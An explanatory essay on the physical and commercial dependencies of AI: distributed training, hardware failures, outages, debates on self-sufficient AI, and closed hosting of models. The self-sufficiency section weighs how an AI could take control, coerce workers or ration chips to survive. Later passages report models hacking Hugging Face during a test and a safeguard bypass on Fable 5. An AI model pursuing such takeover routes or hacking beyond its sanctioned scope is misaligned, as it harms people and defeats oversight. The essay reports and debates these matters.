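Training can be spread across more than one building. Usually, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work out the gradient for their own share of a batch. They average the gradients, change the weights and start on the next batch. Fast cables inside a data centre can carry this traffic, but home connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange of gradients would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take about 5,000 years.

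DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges much rarer. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, which may be 30 or as many as 500, and changes its own copy of the weights as it goes.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, to record how far it has moved and in which direction.
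4. The sites send each other these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and two sites finish with 0.44 and 0.48. The weight fell by 0.06 at one site and 0.02 at the other, an average of 0.04, so plain averaging would give 0.46. The second optimiser adds momentum, which moves the weight somewhat further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard, Rush and colleagues write in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

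If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they send a five-hundredth as much data. Epoch AI reports that this reduces quality only slightly, but the loss grows with the number of sites because each site's copy of the model drifts towards its own share of the training data. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

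Later versions reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep working. Decoupled DiLoCo, the version that Douillard and colleagues describe, also stops sites from delaying each other. A central program collects a fragment from whichever sites report in time, allows a short grace period for slow ones, and gives more influence to sites that have processed more text. If a site breaks down, the others continue, and the failed site receives the current weights when it returns.

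Douillard and colleagues tested this on a 5-billion-parameter model with simulated breakdowns. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight separate groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that continues on the remaining chips after a failure. The two models averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests. The experiments actually ran on thousands of chips, and the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a slightly larger model, with 12 billion parameters, trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

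*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups interested in these methods: large companies that train across several of their own sites, and communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies are interested because ten one-gigawatt sites may be easier to power than one ten-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Either approach keeps the companies' training in data centres.

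In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) doubts that developers need such enormous sites for training. Lockwood, who worked on large training clusters at Microsoft, looked at a couple of dozen recent training runs and found that developers now prefer to spend hours or days training moderately sized models on moderately sized clusters. A short run is easier to staff, and less work is wasted if it fails. The evidence comes from an informal talk that Lockwood describes as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion. Even if the argument is right, a "moderate" cluster, which in Lockwood's example has 10,000 chips rather than 100,000, is still far larger than anything a user owns.

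### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B used the most computation of any completed community training run whose developers have published full results. Lidin and colleagues trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point, with about 17 contributing in an average round. To keep out cheats, the organisers used a program to check the changes proposed by a sample of participants in each round. It tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions, and whether they helped most on the data that the participant was supposed to have used.

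Each round had 30 training steps, which took 20 minutes, followed by about 70 seconds of communication. To keep the exchange short, each participant divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Participants stored what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's differences, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The method reduced each upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

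That is still a lot for a home connection. Lidin and colleagues give the download speed as 500 megabits a second, but fetching 2 GB from each of 17 participants in 70 seconds takes nearly 4 gigabits a second. They may have meant 500 megabytes a second, which would be enough. Each participant also needed at least eight B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

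Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly ahead of the 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, behind LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The comparison is good evidence that training over the internet can work at this scale, but Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023.

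Orion-100B has more parameters but received far less training. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and put each on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. It ran three copies of this chain, using 48 chips in five American data centres. Each stage compressed its results from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB before passing them on, and by the company's account the system trained about 65% as fast as it would have with the chips in one place. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At the 9,000 tokens a second it reported, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years.

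| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B, over the internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Marin, planned total | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4, xAI's frontier model of 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Of the order of 10^26 |

The Grok 4 figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs over the internet before Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. Those earlier runs took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, so Covenant-72B didn't narrow the gap. Supporters plan larger runs, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes one for a trillion-parameter model.

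Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the organisers have to find the computers. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about enough to train a frontier model of the GPT-4 generation. A network as well funded as Bitcoin could do much more. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that networks have room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

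Some kinds of training suit scattered computers better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Distant machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the weights and send back only text. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. But the project started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, so someone had already done the more expensive part of the training.

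These projects remove the need for one particular building, but they do not make a model self-contained, because each machine still depends on many others for most of the work. Orion's chips were still in data centres, and Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of Cloudflare, a large internet company.

### Training on a single chip

In *MegaTrain*, Yuan and colleagues describe a way to train language models with more than 100 billion parameters at full precision on a single GPU, a graphics chip of the kind used for AI. Their system solves the memory problem, but that does not mean a person could train a large model without a data centre. It keeps the weights, gradients and running averages in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower than a GPU's but much cheaper. It copies one layer at a time to the GPU, does the arithmetic, and discards the copy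 while the next layer is arriving. In the backward pass, the GPU sends the gradients back and the computer's main processor updates the weights.

In this way, they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. A model of that size only just fits, since it needs 1.44 TB at 12 bytes a parameter. On the gaming card, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model, while a widely used alternative ran out of memory.

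But the models in the study already existed. Yuan and colleagues checked the quality of the training by fine-tuning two of them on about 276,500 mathematics problems. The larger, with 14 billion parameters, went from 37.6% to 92.5% correct on similar problems. That is useful work for a single machine, and they present the system mainly as a tool for fine-tuning.

Training a model from scratch on one chip would take centuries. The gaming card processed 341 tokens a second with the 14-billion-parameter model, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 1,400 years. A GH200, a data-centre chip with fast access to ordinary memory, sustained about 250 trillion operations a second on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, training the 30-billion-parameter example would take about 340 years. The same speeds are practical for fine-tuning. Even the gaming card can process 29 million tokens in a day,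 enough to adapt a model to a company's documents over a weekend.

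## Who keeps the machines running, and what happens when they stop?

Technicians, software engineers and power-station staff keep a data centre running, and factories on several continents make the parts they install. When a chip fails, software can often restart the job or stop using the faulty server, but it can't replace a cable or make a new chip.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known record of failures is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Data Center Dynamics attributes 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' fast memory and 35 to network switches and cables. The chips work in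 step on the same calculation, so one failure halts the whole job. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Meta has since published figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware again caused 78% of them. Faulty GPU computation used to be the most common cause, but Meta now quickly isolates the chips responsible, and memory faults are now the most common. Only two of the nearly 700 interruptions came from cooling.

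Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a much smaller cluster of newer Nvidia B200 chips that a group of companies used to train Solar Open, a Korean language model.

| Training run | GPUs | Failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, largest model | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |

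The last column assumes eight GPUs per server for the later Meta job. The three teams counted failures slightly differently, and 17 failures are too few to show that the newer chips are less reliable.

At one failure per 50,000 hours, a single chip would run for almost six years before failing. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses the same rate to show that a system with a million such chips would have a failure every three minutes. The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations used a higher rate of one failure per chip per year.

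Frequent failures matter most in training. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Like Decoupled DiLoCo, their method lets the other groups of chips continue while one restarts, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%. Failures are easier to handle when a model is answering users. Each copy runs on a fairly small number of chips, so a fault affects only the people using that copy, and the operator can send their next requests to another.

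### What software can repair

On the Solar Open cluster, the program that controls each GPU records a numbered code when it detects a fault. Depending on the code, the remedy is to restart the training program, reset the GPU or reboot its server. If a server is unusable, the management software moves its work to one of three spare servers. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages.

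Lablup examined 12 episodes in which software kept trying to restart a failed job, usually every 11 minutes. A third succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours instead of 3.3. Four successes are weak evidence, though, and people may have handled the harder cases. Repeated restarts also can't fix a persistent fault. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of use. Two of these had repeatedly slowed down, which held up all the others, and the operators found out only by comparing the speeds of different sessions.

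Meta has automated more of the search for faults. Its engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang, and their software identified the right server 97.8% of the time. But a chip can produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the clue was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters.

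Automatic fault handling can take a broken server out of a job, but someone still has to repair it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many failures need repair by the supplier. If every failure put a machine permanently out of use, 54–78% of the machines would still work after a year without repairs, and 5–30% after five years. This overstates the decline, because a reset brings some machines back, but it gives an idea of how long automatic fault handling could still have healthy machines to use.

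### Cooling, power and spare parts

A failed chip is routine, but a cooling or power failure can stop a whole building. On 7 May 2026, cooling failed at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that the overheating led to a power loss, and some customers' machines were still down the next morning. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* says that Amazon advised customers to switch to another group of data centres in the region. This was fairly easy for customers who had prepared for it and harder for the rest.

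War can do more lasting damage. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. A provider can move work to another country if it has spare machines there, but someone still has to rebuild the site.

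The replacement parts come from a long supply chain. Miners extract very pure quartz, other companies turn it into silicon wafers, and a chip factory etches circuits into the wafers using lithography machines, which print patterns with light. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. It also says that each step in making the most advanced chips has only a few key suppliers, in different parts of the world. If a distant factory stops delivering, a data centre with power, staff and a full set of model weights can still lose capacity as its GPUs wear out.

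### Outages of 2025 and 2026

On 9 June 2025, shortly before midnight in California, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. The update restarted a program that manages network connections, which conflicted with another program, and the servers lost the routes they needed to reach other machines. By OpenAI's account, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from outside software failed at the peak. The chips were intact, but engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting them and had to reinstall the system software on the affected machines. Full recovery took more than 15 hours.

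OpenAI (2026) attributes an outage on 23 July 2026 to a similar problem at an outside infrastructure provider, where failed network maintenance disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service returned after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then disrupted it again. The last services recovered almost seven hours after the outage began. Two days later, an incompatible configuration update disrupted the system that checks users' identities. OpenAI lists two periods of errors that morning, lasting 51 and 34 minutes.

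All three of these outages began with maintenance work. If people stopped changing the software, a data centre might run more smoothly for a few days, until unrepaired faults began to disrupt it.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and the chatbot Grok had problems at the same time on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error and applied a fix after 34 minutes, though it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. It apologised to other companies that use the centre, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

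Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT that day. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that the problems spread to Cursor, a programming tool that uses several companies' models, because Grok and Claude were failing at the same time. A customer using two suppliers as a precaution could have lost both that morning.

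Complaints to Downdetector are a poor measure of how many people a fault affects. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes a fault on 1 December 2026 that affected only the pages where business customers check their usage, yet more than 80% of the complaints were about ChatGPT. Operators' own records also include many small faults. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or about 18 a month.

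A local model would have kept working through all of these outages, but it depends on a single machine. A data centre with thousands of chips always has a broken one somewhere, and users rarely notice because another takes over. A desktop may run for years without a fault, but when its only graphics card fails, the model stops. An owner with a backup can copy the weights to a new computer in minutes, though that computer comes from much the same supply chain as the data centre's hardware.

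### Could AI systems take over the upkeep?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support the AI systems. At first, the systems could make room for more copies by distilling themselves into smaller models. To keep growing, they would have to mine materials, make chips, and construct buildings and power stations.

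If people still ran the power stations and then stopped, AI systems able to operate every station might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI systems being able to do this work and actually doing it, because companies will race to automate chip production as soon as they can. At the start of 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

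Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects AI to need humans for decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mainly about robots, factories and practical knowledge.

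*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves, from self-repair to resource extraction, and concludes that developing all of them could take more than a century. But its difficulty ratings came from language models, so the study is weak evidence either way.

### Robot hands and the cost of repairs

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects well enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors to record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. She also gave the usual reply that robots can use different senses from ours, as driverless cars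 use lasers and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

Cotra thinks the robots' software is holding them back more than their bodies are, as she believes it did with driverless cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands a year. Lee concedes part of this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

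Lee worries more about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. When he saw small delivery robots from a company called Starship working six years earlier, he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

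Cotra asks Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. At that rate, production would grow from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million a year in ten years, and to 100 million a year in between 13 and 14 years. That is close to Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the robots now on sale count as the start of that trend.

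Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out.

Repair time matters as much as how often robots break down. If 10 million robots each broke down once a week, and another robot could fit a new motor in four hours, about 240,000 robots working around the clock could keep up with the repairs. If each breakdown instead meant a week at the factory, half the robots would be out of service at any time. A robot that other robots can easily repair would therefore be a bigger step towards self-sufficiency than one that lasts slightly longer.

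### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any manual. An AI system that had read every textbook could have the same difficulty restarting the factories.

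Cotra has two answers. Companies may train AI systems on these jobs while the experts are still there, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI systems may become good enough at learning that they can take on an unfamiliar job, do it badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Her forecast assumes that automation of physical work and of software will advance together.

Lee questions whether profit gives chipmakers much reason to replace their remaining workers. He says chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and keep people mainly for when something goes wrong. Replacing them would save on salaries but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects, so anything that helped to build and staff new factories would be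 very valuable. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the main shortage is of expert knowledge, which is hard to pass on even to other people.

Collier points out that a chip factory also needs ores, transport and thousands of components, and that there is less money in automating many of the jobs involved in supplying these. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs. Language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing together from a broad range of text, and she thinks robots will learn physical work in a similar way. This is the least certain part of her case, because the robots would have to do jobs that nobody had trained them for.

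### How many people would still be needed?

Full self-sufficiency means no humans are needed. Cotra also asks about a weaker version, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI system tells them to. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. He thinks a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

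Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee objects that so few people couldn't be everywhere they were needed, however well an AI system directed them. A robot may do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, but someone has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Other people have to replace cables on telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect them. The two largely agree about the present. Cotra guesses that AI systems now need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee doesn't dispute it.

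Cotra also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such a different technology could take decades to develop.

### If the maintainers disappeared

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone at once would probably destroy itself too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace worn-out chips.

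A very capable AI system could perhaps work out how to do all of these jobs itself. AI Impacts answers that it couldn't be sure without trying, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It might instead persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of many people around the world. AI Impacts accepts that an AI system might not care whether it survived, but the usual argument that AI would seek power assumes long-term goals, which would give it a reason to stay in existence.

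A reader commenting below the essay objects that it overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI system's position. For example, the system might run on a small share of the world's chips and keep the rest switched off as spares, which could make the supply last much longer than a single chip would. Electricity would be harder because the system would need a working supply from the first day.

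Cotra agrees that AI systems could not survive killing everyone unless they had first become self-sufficient. But she thinks they could take control of the world while people still did essential physical work, and could manipulate or coerce some of those people into building what they lacked. The argument from AI Impacts is therefore a reason for an AI system with long-term goals to keep people alive for a time, but not to leave them in charge.

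### Evidence to watch for

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would move towards an earlier date if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly and they became cheaper and easier to repair, even if they were not very good. Cotra wants to track how quickly robot hands are improving, and to know whether anyone could make an excellent one for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is mostly cost. She would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robots made no progress.

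She would also like someone to map the whole process of producing and powering AI, count the people it needs, and repeat the count over time. Data-centre operators could help by publishing the share of hardware faults they fix without a person touching a machine.

Cotra and Lee would interpret some of the results differently. Suppose a chip factory cut its staff from 1,000 to 20 by installing specialised machines. Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects many industries to automate this way and still need people for the last few per cent of the work, so he would wait to see whether robots could replace the remaining 20.

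## How much of the dependence is a choice made by companies and governments?

A large model needs data-centre chips, but there is no technical reason why its users can't own them. Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, fits on four such chips, and a hospital or a bank could keep those on its own premises. Customers can't do the same with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. OpenAI and Google also keep the weights of their best models on machines that they or their partners control. For customers with room for a server cabinet, dependence on these companies' data centres is therefore largely the result of a business decision that the companies could reverse.

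AI companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, so it is hard to say how many customers could run these models if they had the weights. Most individuals couldn't, but many large firms probably could. Those firms would lose much of the saving that comes from sharing chips with other customers.

### Why developers keep the weights

A finished model is a file, and copying the 610 GB of Mistral Large 4 takes about 80 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. Training such a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so a developer that gives a copy of a closed model to one careless customer may lose control of it for good.

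Hosting doesn't prevent every kind of copying, because a rival can distil a model by training another one on its answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's abilities to smaller models. Releasebot's collection of OpenAI announcements, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026, at $5 per million output tokens. At that price, 800,000 examples would cost $20,000 if each ran to 5,000 tokens. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users to extract data automatically, share accounts or resell access, and it can enforce those terms because every request passes through its servers. In 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model.

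The same arrangement lets a company charge by use. For Terra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of input, or five cents if the input is already cached from an earlier request. A company that sold the weights outright would find it much harder to charge a heavy user more than a light one. OpenAI can also change its prices quickly, and on 30 July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, another of its models, by 80% (*Release notes*, 2026). Customers benefit too, since they can try a model for a few dollars without buying a machine.

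Hosting a model also lets its developer train on conversations, where users agree, and see which requests fail. If the model runs on a customer's isolated server, the developer gets neither kind of information unless the customer sends reports back.

### Safeguards that the user can't remove

Developers also give safety reasons for hosting, and these became much more specific in 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the model, but an important one is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can block them.

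Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who finds a trick that gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. The company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate people with legitimate work. When a classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

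Fable 5's main protection against misuse in cyberattacks is its classifiers, which work because Anthropic runs the computers. Someone who held the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which lets it investigate tricks that worked and fix the weaknesses they exploited. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy has real downsides with customers.

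OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the general release on 3 September, says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake.

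The safety case for central hosting is weaker than it looks if the company doesn't monitor its models, because it can only act on problems it notices. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. It then deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, which was easy because it hosted the model itself, and added more monitoring of its agents.

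### Retiring GPT-5.5

OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex on 14 October 2026, about six months after releasing it. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* says that OpenAI directed Codex users to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Developers who called GPT-5.5 from their own software could keep using it. OpenAI was therefore still running the model, and subscribers lost access because the company had changed what it offered them.

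Companies also have an engineering reason for such decisions, since a model with few users can't fill its batches. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the older models o3 and GPT-4.5, it cited their limited usage and said it wanted to serve its newer models better. Software developers eventually lose old models too. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum that reproduces an email from the company, lists models due to shut down for developers on 23 July 2026, including a programming version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's stated reasons are reliability and a simpler choice of models.

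Users can be very attached to a particular model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after complaints. Quartz (2026) reports that users started petitions to bring it back, and that some called the model their best friend. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model. It still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users had no copy of the model to fall back on.

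A host can also replace or alter a model while still displaying the same name. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on a newer model. In October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans, but left the main version for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. Few people will object to less flattery, but a company could make less welcome changes the same way, and users without the weights would find it difficult to prove what had changed.

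### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can use this power too. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

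The suspension also affected customers who bought the model through other companies. Vercel, which offers models from many developers through one service, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when access would return. Customers couldn't get around the suspension with a second account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the order covered the model wherever it ran.

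Anthropic traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, and says all of them could. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts routine programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

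The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about central hosting. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could have stopped almost all use of it within hours, and Anthropic could have repaired the safeguards before anyone got it back. No maker of cars or medicines can recall a product that quickly. But because of one letter, everyone who had started to rely on the model also lost it, though most of them had done nothing wrong. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

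Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said this order did not meet that standard. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. Its claim about the other eight models is more useful than its general assurances, because outsiders with the report could check it. If the claim is right, suspending Fable 5 removed very little of the capability that caused the alarm.

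### A release that nobody can recall

One of the eight was Kimi K2.7. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, releases the Kimi models with open weights, and no directive can reach every copy of such a model. The developer can stop offering the file, warn users or publish a safer version, but people who already have the file can ignore all of this and keep using the model as before. They can also use LoRA to train away many of the model's refusals on a modest budget.

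The permanence of published weights also protects users. A laboratory can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and a firm can build a product without worrying that its supplier will retire the model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who liked the model could have paid any willing host to keep it running. But OpenAI could not have corrected those copies' tendency to validate whatever users said.

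The value of recalling a model depends on how far it is ahead of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model can give defenders time. Anthropic's trusted partners, for example, can use Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Once an open model catches up, keeping the closed model on guarded servers protects the developer's income much more than the public.

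Theft could remove that lead at once. A stolen closed model can be run like an open-weight model, without its developer's classifiers. Central hosting keeps the number of copies small but makes each one very valuable to a thief.

### Why customers want their own servers

Many organisations dislike sending their work to a developer. A law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, and if the developer keeps the firm's prompts for 30 days, they could leak from there too. A defence ministry has secrets that it can't put on a foreign company's computers.

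Some governments also want the machines within their own borders. Providers have responded by letting certain customers choose the country where inference takes place. This can satisfy a rule about where data goes, but the provider decides which models to offer there. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, it did not offer the model to customers who require inference in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI said the limit depended on where the model ran, not on where the customer was.

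A government does not have full control over servers just because they are in its country. American courts can order an American company to produce data it holds abroad, and the Fable directive applied to foreigners everywhere. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Paris running American models would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June. A country that mainly fears being cut off needs weights that no foreign supplier can disable and people who know how to run them. Open-weight models meet the first need, which helps explain why governments outside the United States and China are interested in them even when better models are available.

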